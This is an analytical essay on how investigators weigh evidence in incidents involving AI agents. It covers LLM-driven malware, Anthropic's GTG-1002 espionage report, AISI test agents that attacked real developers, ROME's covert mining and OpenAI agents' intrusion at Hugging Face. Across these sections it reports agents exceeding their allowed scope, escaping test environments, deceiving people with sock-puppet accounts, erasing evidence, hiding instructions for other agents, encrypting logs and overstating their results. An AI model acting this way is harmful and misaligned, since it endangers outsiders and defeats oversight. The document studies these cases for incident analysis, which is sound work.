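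The OECD's monitor sorts AI news into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it could occur. Its entry *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025) classed PromptLock as a hazard. That classification would also have been right on 26 August, before anyone knew who had written the program.

### What the prototype did in the laboratory

The university team's evidence that its program worked came only from its own machines. *Ransomware 3.0* (Raz, Udeshi and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on a personal computer, a company server and a small industrial controller. For each test, the team hid ten sensitive files among a few hundred files in total. They used gpt-oss-20b, the model named in ESET's samples, and a larger model from the same family. With the smaller model, the program sent files out in 50% of runs on the personal computer, encrypted them in 80% of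 runs on the server and destroyed them in 90% of runs on the controller. With the larger model, the rates were 70%, 90% and 100%.

The destruction function worked in these tests but seemed unfinished to ESET, so the samples on VirusTotal may not have been the version the team evaluated. The team stated that it had released no usable ransomware samples, which is hard to reconcile with an upload to a site that malware analysts search. The university's explanation, in NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware*, is that the program won't function outside a lab. This is plausible because the program can't do much without a server to run the model and answer its requests.

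The tests also show that an investigator might find little evidence if somebody did use such a program. The program ran the model's scripts in memory without saving them to disk, and no two scripts in the experiments were identical. An investigator who recovered the program would have the instructions to the model but not the code that had run. In one closely monitored run on the server, the program encrypted nine of the ten sensitive files. The most frequent system calls (requests from a program to the operating system) included reads but no writes, and processor and disk activity stayed mostly low.

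Raz and colleagues knew what had happened in that run because they could compare the files before and after. They had also sent the model's traffic through a gateway that stored every request and reply. A real victim would have the damaged files, but the record of what the model wrote would probably be on a server that the attacker controlled.

### LAMEHUG and the emails that carried it

A month before the PromptLock announcement, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, reported a program with a similar design. CERT-UA calls it LAMEHUG, and Google calls it PROMPTSTEAL. The program prompted a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba to write commands for collecting documents and system information. It accessed the model through Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models.

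CERT-UA found LAMEHUG after receiving reports of suspicious emails on 10 July 2025, according to The Hacker News' *CERT-UA Discovers LAMEHUG Malware* (2025). The sender had emailed government bodies from a compromised account, posing as a ministry official, with the program attached in an archive. CERT-UA published its findings on 17 July, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands*.

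The emails distinguish this case from PromptLock. A program found on VirusTotal could have come from a criminal, a student or a company testing its defences. Here, somebody used a stolen account and a false identity to email the program to a government mailbox, which is very hard to explain unless they were trying to use it against the recipient. The evidence also came from the targets, so whoever wrote the program had no control over that evidence.

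However, an email shows only that the program arrived. To steal files, the program still had to be opened by someone, get an answer from the model and send the files out. SSSCIP's *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), a statement by the Ukrainian agency that CERT-UA belongs to, describes what the program was designed to do after infection. It gives no number of infected machines or stolen files.

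In *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), Google Threat Intelligence Group says that it identified APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, using the program against Ukraine, and that this was the first time it had observed malware querying a language model in live operations. The report doesn't give a number of victims either. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attackers and their tools, states that victims launched the program by opening the attachments and that it sent their files to the attackers. MITRE compiles its entries from published reports, so its statement shouldn't count as an additional record.

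Hugging Face's logs could in principle show when the program requested commands and from which address. They would be less useful for identifying who was responsible. Google thinks the program probably used stolen access tokens, so the accounts in those logs would belong to other people.

The status column in Google's overview lists PROMPTSTEAL as "Observed in operations" and PromptLock as "Experimental". PROMPTFLUX, also listed as experimental, prompted Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code, but its developers had disabled some unfinished features and Google saw no ability to compromise a victim's machine. MalTerminal, which the security firm SentinelOne discovered, belongs with the experimental programs for now. The Hacker News (2025) reports no evidence that anybody deployed it and says it may have been a proof of concept or a tool for authorised security tests.

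### Anthropic's account of GTG-1002

Anthropic was in a different position from ESET because the attackers had used its own service. It detected suspicious activity in Claude Code, its coding agent, in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) on 13 November and named the attackers' group GTG-1002.

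In Anthropic's account, people chose the targets and built a framework that divided the attacks into small technical tasks. They gave these tasks to several instances of Claude, pretending that the work was defensive testing for a legitimate security company. Claude then looked for weaknesses, exploited some, collected credentials and sorted stolen data. People reviewed its findings and approved the most important steps.

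| Claim | Support in Anthropic's publications |
|---|---|
| The group targeted roughly 30 organisations | Types of organisation, such as technology companies and government agencies, but no names |
| A "handful" of the intrusions succeeded | A statement that Anthropic's investigation validated them, without the method |
| Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work | A description of request rates, volumes and activity patterns, without the data |
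| The group worked for the Chinese state | A statement of high confidence, without the grounds |

Anthropic also says that it can see only how people used Claude. Its logs would not show any work the attackers did by hand, with other models or with other software, unless the results were passed to Claude.

### How much of the work Claude did

The figure of 80–90% depends on what counts as a unit of work, which Anthropic does not define. In one of its two worked examples, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spends two to ten minutes on review and approval. In the other, Claude spends two to six hours extracting a database, while a person spends five to twenty minutes. Measured by time, Claude did between 86% and 99% of the work in these examples. Measured by the number of listed steps, it did five out of seven (71%) in one example and nine out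 of eleven (82%) in the other.

None of these measures includes the time people spent building the framework or any other work they may have done outside Claude. The 80–90% figure is therefore best read as a share of the attack work that Anthropic could see.

Anthropic's main evidence for Claude's independence is speed. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic originally wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. Even the corrected rate is too fast for a person typing instructions one by one, so it is good evidence of automation.

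The request rate is weaker evidence that Claude was making the decisions. An ordinary program can also send several requests a second from a fixed list, and Anthropic says that the attackers' framework tracked the attack and managed the transitions between phases. To find out how often Claude chose the next step, an investigator would have to read the transcripts, which were available to Anthropic but not to readers of its report.

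Anthropic also points out that Claude received far more data than it wrote, and takes this as confirmation that Claude was analysing stolen information. A large input shows that Claude was processing something, but whether the information was stolen or worth stealing depends on what the files were.

### Why a claim of success is not proof of a break-in

Anthropic reported that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data" during the operation. It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The attackers had to check its results, even though they had access to the machines it was working from. (Agents also make false statements about their own work in ordinary use, where nobody is attacking anyone.)

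A transcript could contain the message "I obtained administrator credentials for the customer database" even if Claude had invented the credentials, found an expired password, found a password for a demonstration database that the company had made public, or found a working password and never logged in. There was a break-in only if Claude used the password to get into the company's real system.

The tool results in the transcript can rule out some possibilities. But here the attackers' own software produced the results and passed them to Claude. A login to a practice machine could also look identical to one at a real company, as with AgentDojo's simulated bank. Real customer records would be more convincing if someone at the company could confirm they were not already public.

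Overstatement is a bigger problem when most attacks fail. Suppose the "handful" of successful intrusions was four out of 30, and that Claude claimed success in 95% of the real successes and 30% of the failures. (These two rates are invented, since Anthropic published none.) On average, Claude would claim 3.8 real successes and 7.8 false ones, so only about a third of its claims would be true. If it claimed success in just 5% of the failures, about three quarters would be true. An investigator who counted the claims without knowing the error rate could badly overestimate the number of victims.

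Anthropic evidently did more than count such claims, because it reported a handful of validated intrusions among roughly 30 targets. "Validated" could mean, for example, that the victims found matching entries in their own logs, or that Anthropic's staff read the tool results and judged them convincing. Anthropic says it notified affected organisations but does not say whether any confirmed a break-in. The investigation of OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face shows more fully how a provider's logs can be matched with a victim's.

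Some press coverage also failed to distinguish attempts from effects. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported that, according to Anthropic, the attack was ultimately prevented. Anthropic had actually said that it disrupted the operation after some intrusions had succeeded.

### The case for a state sponsor

Anthropic says in its announcement that it has high confidence that GTG-1002 was a Chinese state-sponsored group. The full report describes the operation as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and mentions signs that the attackers handed continuing access to other teams. The targets would also interest an intelligence service. These features make a state sponsor more likely, but a capable criminal group could share several of them, and none points to China in particular.

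A provider may have better evidence that it does not publish, such as payment details, addresses, working hours or the language of the prompts. Anthropic did not say which of these, if any, it relied on. It stated "high confidence", but readers cannot check whether that confidence was justified. China's foreign ministry responded that the country does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. A government would probably say this whether or not it was involved, so the denial is weak evidence either way.

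IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* reproduces a post by somebody who gave the report to Claude and asked if it contained any evidence of Chinese state sponsorship. Claude's answer was that it contained none. This got attention because Anthropic makes Claude, but the answer was based only on the published text, not on Anthropic's investigation. It is slightly too strong, since the report gives circumstantial details, but correct in that Anthropic did not explain the attribution.

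Anthropic has since disclosed more about another group. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) connects a group it calls GTG-20006 to Russian espionage. Anthropic says that its attribution agrees with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a known Russian operation, and that one operator is a Russian speaker with a particular online handle. Language and a handle can both be faked, but other investigators can search their own records for the handle and may find something that contradicts Anthropic's account.

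### The dispute over indicators

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the GTG-1002 report had no indicators of compromise and left little room for outside validation, according to CyberScoop. A security specialist who writes as djnn argued that a threat report should tell other people about a new type of attack and give them artefacts to work with. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, which quotes djnn, adds that Anthropic did not name any of the open-source tools that the attackers had used.

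*An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* points out that without indicators, defenders can't find out whether the same group attacked them. Anthropic could notify the organisations it recognised in its logs, but any others that the attackers had reached without using Claude would have nothing to search for.

Some critics also argued that AI agents could not yet carry out such long tasks without human help. This was some reason for doubt in November 2025, but agents have become much more capable since. Neither their earlier limits nor their later ability shows whether Anthropic's account was accurate. The complaint about missing evidence does not depend on what agents can do.

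Indicators would have helped test only some of Anthropic's claims. If Anthropic had published the attackers' IP addresses with dates, an organisation could have searched its network logs for them. A match would have suggested an attempted attack, and a successful login from the same address would have been good evidence of a break-in. But a server's log would not show whether Claude or a person had chosen to send a request. Outsiders would have needed a sample of the transcripts to check the 80–90% figure.

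ESET published fingerprints of the PromptLock samples, so anyone with a copy of the samples could check them and confirm that the program existed. The announcement also reached the people who had written the program, and they corrected the record within days. But nobody could determine from the fingerprints whether the program had ever attacked a victim.

Anthropic gave no reason in the report for leaving out indicators. *Anthropic's paper smells like bullshit*, a summary of a forum discussion, includes one possible reason, which is that state-backed attackers change their servers quickly, so published addresses soon go out of date. That is a good reason not to rely on old addresses to block new attacks, but a company could still use them in November to search its September logs. The US cybersecurity agency and its foreign partners had recently published detailed indicators for continuing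 Chinese espionage, so they evidently thought publishing them was worthwhile.

A stronger reason is that some indicators would have produced many false matches. Anthropic says the attackers relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools. Legitimate testers also use such tools, so a tool's file fingerprint would be weak evidence of who had used it. Beaumont thought existing defences would probably detect these tools anyway. Addresses can be misleading too. The people behind LAMEHUG controlled it through legitimate servers they had compromised, and publishing such a server's address may expose another victim.

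Publication can also help attackers. The New York University team withheld scripts, requests to the model and behavioural data because it feared that criminals would use them. Anthropic could reasonably have worried about publishing the prompts that got Claude to take part, or about revealing how it detected the group. Neither concern would have stopped it from publishing a dated list of addresses with victims' addresses removed.

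Anthropic said that it had shared information with affected organisations, authorities and industry partners, so some defenders may have received indicators privately. That would have met much of the practical need for indicators, but everyone else still had to rely on Anthropic's word. A statement from a government agency or a victim that it had matched Anthropic's records to an intrusion would have helped a good deal to confirm the account, even without technical details.

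MITRE later added the campaign to its catalogue. Its entry repeats Anthropic's figure of about 30 targets but describes the attackers as a "likely China nexus" group, which is more cautious than Anthropic's wording. The entry makes the case easier to find and cite, but it would corroborate the break-ins only if MITRE had drawn on a record from outside Anthropic, such as a victim's log.

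## Attempts and effects in the UK AI Security Institute's 122 test runs

Anthropic saw the GTG-1002 campaign only through its own service. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had a fuller view in July 2026, when agents in one of its tests targeted people outside the test. AISI had set the task and had the transcripts, and much of the agents' activity was on public web pages.

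The test used cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks where an agent has to find a hidden piece of data. AISI was comparing a new range with an older one, and ran seven models a total of 122 times. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. This meant they did not need to escape from their test environment, whereas OpenAI's agents escaped from theirs before the Hugging Face intrusion. AISI also switched off the filters that model companies use to block cyberattacks. The public does not get these models in this configuration.

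### From one alert to 19 actions

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The staff running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). The alert was weak evidence of harm, since Tor has many lawful uses. But the staff soon found that the agent, which ran on Anthropic's model Mythos 5, had opened a pull request (a proposed code change) containing malware on a real open-source project on GitHub.

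AISI stopped all runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Over the following days, it reviewed all 122 runs with automated transcript scans and expert reading. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, all between 25 and 28 July. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the agent behind the pull request had spent 34 hours on its attack.

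| Model | Runs | Runs with an unsanctioned action | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

AISI counted distinct actions that went beyond the scope of the test and, according to its technical report (quoted in Willison, 2026), took place on the live internet. An action was "unsanctioned" if AISI had not authorised it, even if the agent had not disobeyed an order. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do on the internet.

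AISI says the 19 actions clustered into a few connected behaviours and that most came from one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so they were not 19 separate incidents. The actions also varied greatly in seriousness. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) lists an appeal against an account suspension alongside the attempt to spread malware.

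Even the ten runs were not fully independent. One agent left public messages that offered to cooperate with other agents on the same task and explained how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used what it had left, so some of their actions might not have happened without the earlier ones.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%, but these rates are hard to compare. The Hacker News cautions that AISI had not established that it tested the models under matching conditions. In some runs, for example, a faulty task prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going out of scope.

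*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study by AISI staff, made a fairer comparison. It ran Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol five times each on every one of 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 7%. The difference in July was therefore probably not just an accident of the setup. However, every challenge began with a summary of many failed attempts, to resemble the incident, so 60% is not an estimate for hacking tests in general.

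### Attempts, failures and limited effects

AISI says that the most serious attempts failed and that some actions had a limited real-world effect. Press accounts of the technical report, including iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026), give more detail.

| What agents did | What came of it |
|---|---|
| Proposed a malicious change to an open-source project | The maintainer closed the request without merging it |
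| Used false identities to press for approval | People argued with the false accounts, but the maintainer did not approve the change |
| Sent emails and files to two developers | The messages went out; AISI counts the attempt as unsuccessful |
| Hid instructions for other people's coding agents in a public post | A bystander tested the code in an isolated environment, which the agent could then briefly access |
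| Left messages and account details for other agents | Later agents used them |
| Made attack tools reachable from the internet, in four Mythos 5 runs and one GPT-5.6 Sol run | GPT-5.6 Sol's attack on the range failed because it had set up its server in a way that ordinary systems would never contact |

Most of these rows contain both a success and a failure. The agent created accounts, published the code and started a conversation with real people, but it failed to get the code into the project. An investigator will therefore get a clearer answer by asking whether each step had an effect than by asking only whether "the attack" did.

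The bystander's test shows how small the difference between an attempt and an effect can be. The code ran on a system belonging to someone outside the test and gave the agent access to it. This did little damage because the bystander suspected the code and had opened it in an environment meant for such tests. If someone had run the same code on an ordinary laptop, the agent's transcript might have looked much the same, but the laptop would have been compromised.

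The agent's plan could not have achieved its goal, because neither the project nor its developers had any connection to the test. The agent had found the project through a keyword search and wrongly concluded that a machine in the range would automatically install the project's next release. The plan could still have harmed other people. According to The Hacker News, if the maintainer had accepted the change, it would have compromised anyone developing the software and anyone who later downloaded an installer.

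### No harm found and no harm done

In August, AISI wrote in its technical report that no real-world harm had resulted "to the best of our knowledge". By 23 October, AISI (2026) was writing that "no real-world harm was caused". The August statement is limited to what investigators found, so the October statement follows from it only if any harm would have come to AISI's attention.

That assumption is reasonable for the pull request, because the project's public history would show if the maintainer had merged the code. It is also fairly reasonable for the files sent to developers. If someone had run one and the agent had gained access to their computer, the connection should appear in the agent's tool results or in AISI's network logs.

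The assumption is weaker for things that the agents left in public. iTnews reports that one Mythos 5 agent posted its own GitHub credentials where other agents could find them. A stranger could have found them too, and AISI's transcripts would not show what the stranger did with the account, though GitHub's login records might. The attack tools that agents made reachable from the internet raise the same problem.

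The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* (2026) does not apply these distinctions consistently. Its description says that no resulting harm was identified, but it lists software developers, maintainers and GitHub users as allegedly harmed by the systems.

Three sources outside the transcripts provide evidence about the case. GitHub confirmed that some of the activity broke its terms of service, and it worked with AISI to remove what the agent had left and notify the users the agent had dealt with. This is good evidence that the accounts and posts were real, which a transcript alone might not have established, but it doesn't show that nobody was harmed. The maintainer closed the pull request for security reasons and confirmed that it contained a program for installing malware. This is the best evidence that the main attack failed. The bystander, a university student, ran the code and reached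 the same conclusion about it.

The public discussion on GitHub is less reliable, because the agent wrote part of it. After the student warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and rewrote the history of the proposed change to remove the evidence. It then posted from a second account, claiming to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. Anyone who arrived then would have seen a harmless-looking change, one accuser and two users who disagreed. The student, who did not know that both accounts belonged to an AI agent, began to doubt the finding, according to SC Media, but then confirmed it by running the code.

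The same agent used both accounts, so the second only appeared to corroborate the first. The transcript revealed the deception. A summary of the agent's reasoning, which Willison reproduces, includes a plan to delay the second account's post so that it would seem independent. Without the transcript, GitHub might have been able to link the accounts from its own records, but other readers would have had to guess whether they were connected.

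AISI also planned an independent review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. In August the two were still deciding its scope, and in late October Järviniemi and colleagues wrote that AISI was sharing the transcripts with METR, so there were no findings yet to compare with AISI's. METR could use the transcripts to check whether 19 is a reasonable count and whether AISI interpreted the agents' actions fairly. To say more about harm, it would also need records from GitHub and the message recipients.

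### Whether the agent thought its targets were real

In August, AISI could not say with certainty when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. At one stage in the transcript, the agent reasoned that it was more likely that "GitHub is genuinely real", but it still seems to have concluded that the developers were part of the exercise. These views are compatible, since a test designer could plant fictional people on a real website.

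Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether this mistake explained the attack. During a long task, software periodically replaces the agent's earlier context with a summary so that it can keep working. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no link to the test. They then let models continue from there, with another program simulating the results of every tool call. They also asked the models directly about the situation.

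With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm real people and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every trial, even with all 16 clarifications. The researchers counted preparation for an attack as continuing. An explicit prohibition changed its behaviour much more than factual clarifications about the target did. When the researchers added a section that told it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 trials.

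If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it believed the maintainer was fictional, correcting that belief should have stopped it. The researchers suggest that it engaged in "motivated reasoning", tending to reach whatever conclusion let it continue the task. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all in favour of the maintainer being simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant. Many human developers have such a file, so it is not evidence that the maintainer was simulated.

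This is good evidence against a simple misunderstanding, but it does not establish what the agent believed in July. The reasoning and the answers both come from the model under investigation, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no clear way to verify them. In all their replays, the researchers also changed an important detail by using neutral wording where the agent's original summary had called the developers "personas". In the real run, the agent may have made a mistake early on and then repeatedly read it back as an established fact.

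Anthropic ran its own replays from a point in the transcript. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0–13% for three other models. AISI and Anthropic analysed the incident separately, but they started from the same transcript and discussed their findings. Their agreement makes an analytical error less likely, but it does not add a second record of the original events.

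### What a scanner's flag is worth

After the incident, AISI scanned about 40,000 older transcripts, containing nearly four million messages, for similar behaviour it might have missed, according to iTnews. A scanner is a sensible way to choose which of so many transcripts to read closely. But when harmful runs are rare, even a very accurate scanner can flag mostly harmless ones.

Suppose that 1 run in 100,000 is harmful, and that a scanner flags 99% of harmful runs and 0.1% of the rest. (These figures are invented.) The probability that a flagged run is harmful is:

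$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{flag})=\frac{0.99\times 0.00001}{0.99\times 0.00001+0.001\times 0.99999}\approx 0.0098$$

In a million runs, the scanner would catch about ten harmful ones and wrongly flag about a thousand harmless ones, so only about 1% of flagged runs are harmful. The flag has a likelihood ratio of 990, which makes it slightly stronger evidence than the server log in the opening example, but the starting probability here is far lower.

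Of the 122 runs from July, 10 contained unsanctioned actions. If the same scanner had searched those runs for such actions with the same error rates, it would have correctly flagged about ten runs and had only about a one in ten chance of raising any false alarms. An investigator should therefore give much more weight to a flag from a group of runs already under suspicion than to one from a large archive.

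Such low error rates are also hard to achieve in hacking tests. The agents are supposed to attack something, so a scanner that looks for attack code would flag nearly every run. The scanner has to recognise that the target is outside the test, and the agent's reasoning may wrongly describe it as part of the test. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a separate incident at Anthropic in which the company's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions seem justified.

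A second scanner with the same error rates would raise the probability from 1% to about 91% if its mistakes were independent of the first scanner's. However, two language models reading the same misleading transcript could easily make the same mistake. A human expert might make it too, but can also check who owns the account or server the agent contacted.

### Firewall alerts during ROME's training

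An earlier case also began with an alert about outgoing traffic, but the published evidence is much more limited. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how a team of Alibaba researchers built ROME, an AI model for agents. The events took place during reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts many tasks and software adjusts it according to how well it does. ROME was not in public use at the time.

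Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the team's training servers, including attempts to reach the internal network and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder, but the violations kept recurring at irregular times. It then compared the firewall's timestamps with its own system data and training records. The traffic consistently coincided with particular episodes (single attempts at a task) in which the agent had called tools and run code. The logs for these episodes contained the tool calls that had led to the traffic.

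The team's software can run tens of thousands of test environments at once, so a match in time between an alert and an agent's activity can be almost no evidence that the agent caused the alert. If at least one agent is running code 95% of the time, an alert caused by an intruder would still coincide with an agent's activity about 95% of the time, and the likelihood ratio would be at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05. The match is much stronger evidence if the alert comes from one particular environment, or if a command in that episode contains the address that the firewall recorded. The team says it found the relevant tool calls, which suggests that it had this stronger kind of evidence. The agent probably couldn't control the firewall, which would make the firewall's alerts independent corroboration.

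Readers cannot check any of this because the team published only a short narrative, with no log excerpts, tool-call traces, or count of alerts or episodes. The most striking claims are that the agent opened a connection that could let an outside machine past the firewall, and that it used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Traffic that resembles mining supports the claim that the agent tried to mine. It would take processor records or a bill to show that the agent diverted computing power and raised costs, as the team says it did.

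The team also says that the task prompts contained no instructions to do any of this, and concludes that the behaviour arose spontaneously during training. But the team built many of its tasks from public code, and a file in one of them could have contained a command to mine or to contact an outside server. The team may have ruled this out, but it did not publish a full transcript of one such episode with the matching firewall entries, which would have let readers check what the agent had read before it acted.

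## How OpenAI's agents were identified as the intruders at Hugging Face

In ROME's case, one team had both the firewall's alerts and the records of what its agents were doing. After a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, the evidence was split between two companies, and neither realised this for several days.

The intruders were agents that OpenAI was running on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI was testing them internally with reduced safeguards. The agents were not supposed to have open access to the internet, but they reached it through Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI used to supply them with software packages.

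### Two investigations of one attack

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company had seen many thousands of actions across many short-lived computing environments, and thought the attacker's software resembled a framework for security research. It did not know which model the agents used, but said it could be a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an open-weight model with no restrictions.

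Neither of the two listed explanations was right. OpenAI had never released the model that carried out most of the intrusion, and OpenAI itself had reduced the safeguards. An investigator who compared only those two explanations might have found that the evidence favoured one of them, even though both were wrong.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9–13 July | The agents take the actions that Hugging Face later reconstructs |
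| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials, and the two companies connect their cases |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' involvement |
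| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed reconstruction |

According to OpenAI's later technical report, the alert concerned unusual requests about identities and permissions, and nothing about it pointed to Hugging Face. The agents that set it off were attacking OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says was not part of the Hugging Face intrusion. While investigating, OpenAI's staff found that an earlier ExploitGym run had used a file on an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The file led them to an account there where agents had been keeping stolen material. The files from that account included credentials for Hugging Face.

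OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to replace those credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a chronology based on a talk OpenAI gave in August, places OpenAI's realisation that its agents were the intruders at this point. The companies therefore found the connection through a routine request, not a search for the intruder. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026), published the same day, still described the intruder only as an autonomous agent system.

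OpenAI had some reason to suspect its own agents earlier. On 27 June, an alert led its staff to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and reach other machines. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after Artifactory had failed, they found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. When Hugging Face described a swarm of agents on 16 July, the signals were a good reason to check whether the agents were OpenAI's, though they would not have shown that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

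### The evidence that matched

The two companies matched three things on 20 July: the credentials, the storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

A credential match is stronger evidence if the credential was hard to get. On 10 July, an agent had found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, where anybody else could have found them too. Hugging Face was also replacing credentials as a precaution, so a match involving one of these 14 would be weak evidence. A credential that existed only inside Hugging Face's production systems would be much stronger evidence, because its holder must have broken in or obtained it from someone who had. OpenAI says Hugging Face had found that an attacker had taken the matching credentials, which suggests the stronger kind, but OpenAI doesn't specify. It concluded only that the match made it possible that the companies were investigating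 the same incident.

Hugging Face had also found the Organization 1 account in its investigation. Two unrelated attackers would be very unlikely to pick the same storage account by chance, but the account's login details had leaked, and the agents had found them in a public archive. Another attacker could have found them there, broken into Hugging Face and stored the stolen credentials in the account, where OpenAI's agents later found them. In that case, OpenAI would still have found the credentials in the account, and Hugging Face would still have found the account in its records, so these first two matches do little to rule out this explanation (their likelihood ratio against it is close to 1). The matches are also not independent, since OpenAI found the credentials in that account.

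The third match is the best evidence. Hugging Face reported that the hostname, or network name, of OpenAI's Artifactory server had appeared in its investigation. An unrelated attacker would have had little reason to mention an internal OpenAI server, but OpenAI's agents were using that server to reach the internet. An attacker who knew the name could have planted it to mislead investigators, but this is far-fetched. OpenAI did not specify in its report what kind of record contained the name, which matters because a record of a network connection would be harder to fake than a line in a script.

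Once the companies knew where to look, they could compare their records of individual events. According to OpenAI, a private 731-megabyte file from Hugging Face arrived in OpenAI's test environment at 17:28 UTC on 12 July. A download of that size should leave a record at both ends, and matching records would be strong evidence that the transfer took place.

The two companies' timelines are also consistent. OpenAI says that an agent extracted a key to Hugging Face's private network at 20:18 on 11 July. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, an Italian technology firm's summary of the reconstruction, the intruder joined that network with such a key at 21:23. However, the two chronologies may not be independent, because the companies were cooperating and OpenAI wrote its report after Hugging Face had published.

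The two accounts disagree in places. In noze's summary, the intruder was running commands with full administrator rights on a third party's machine from 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's first entry for code running there is at 08:30, and its first for confirmed administrator access is at 11:34. OpenAI may have missed an earlier run or required more proof before it called access confirmed. The gap doesn't undermine the attribution and, if anything, suggests that OpenAI didn't simply copy Hugging Face's times.

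OpenAI's admission is also evidence, because a company has little reason to take the blame for a break-in its systems did not commit. It has more reason to understate how far the break-in went, so its statements about what the agents did not do need closer checking than its statements about what they did.

### How Hugging Face rebuilt the attack

Much of the evidence came from a machine that belonged to neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face. The agents had taken over a program that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to the public, and they used it as a base for the whole campaign. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from this base while it was stopping the intrusion.

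Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) presents the resulting reconstruction, and Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its summary of the method. Hugging Face matched the entries in the recovered logs to commands and to submissions made to the test program on the Modal machine. It then compared these with its own platform's logs, including those from the servers that process datasets. It recovered about 17,600 actions (exactly 17,613, according to its animated replay of the attack), which took place between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters.

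Hugging Face needed both the Modal machine's logs and its own platform logs. The agents had administrator rights on the Modal machine and could have altered its logs, so a command recorded there is not proof that anything happened at Hugging Face. A platform log can show that a request arrived, but not necessarily what else the sender was doing. When a command in the machine's logs matches a request in the platform's logs, the investigator has good evidence of both. A command without a matching platform entry may have failed, gone somewhere else or reached a part of the platform that didn't record it.

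The agents could also have altered the platform logs, because they gained administrator rights on at least one production machine. Records kept elsewhere are safer, such as network flow logs, which record how much data passes between machines. An agent that controls a single server usually cannot edit these logs. Hugging Face used them to rule out a bulk copy of one internal database, according to noze.

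Much of the evidence in Hugging Face's logs was unreadable at first because the agents had split their messages into pieces, encrypted them and compressed them. According to noze, an ordinary search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets that Hugging Face found after reproducing the encryption key. Before then, an investigator who searched for a particular password and found nothing could not have ruled out that the agents had taken it.

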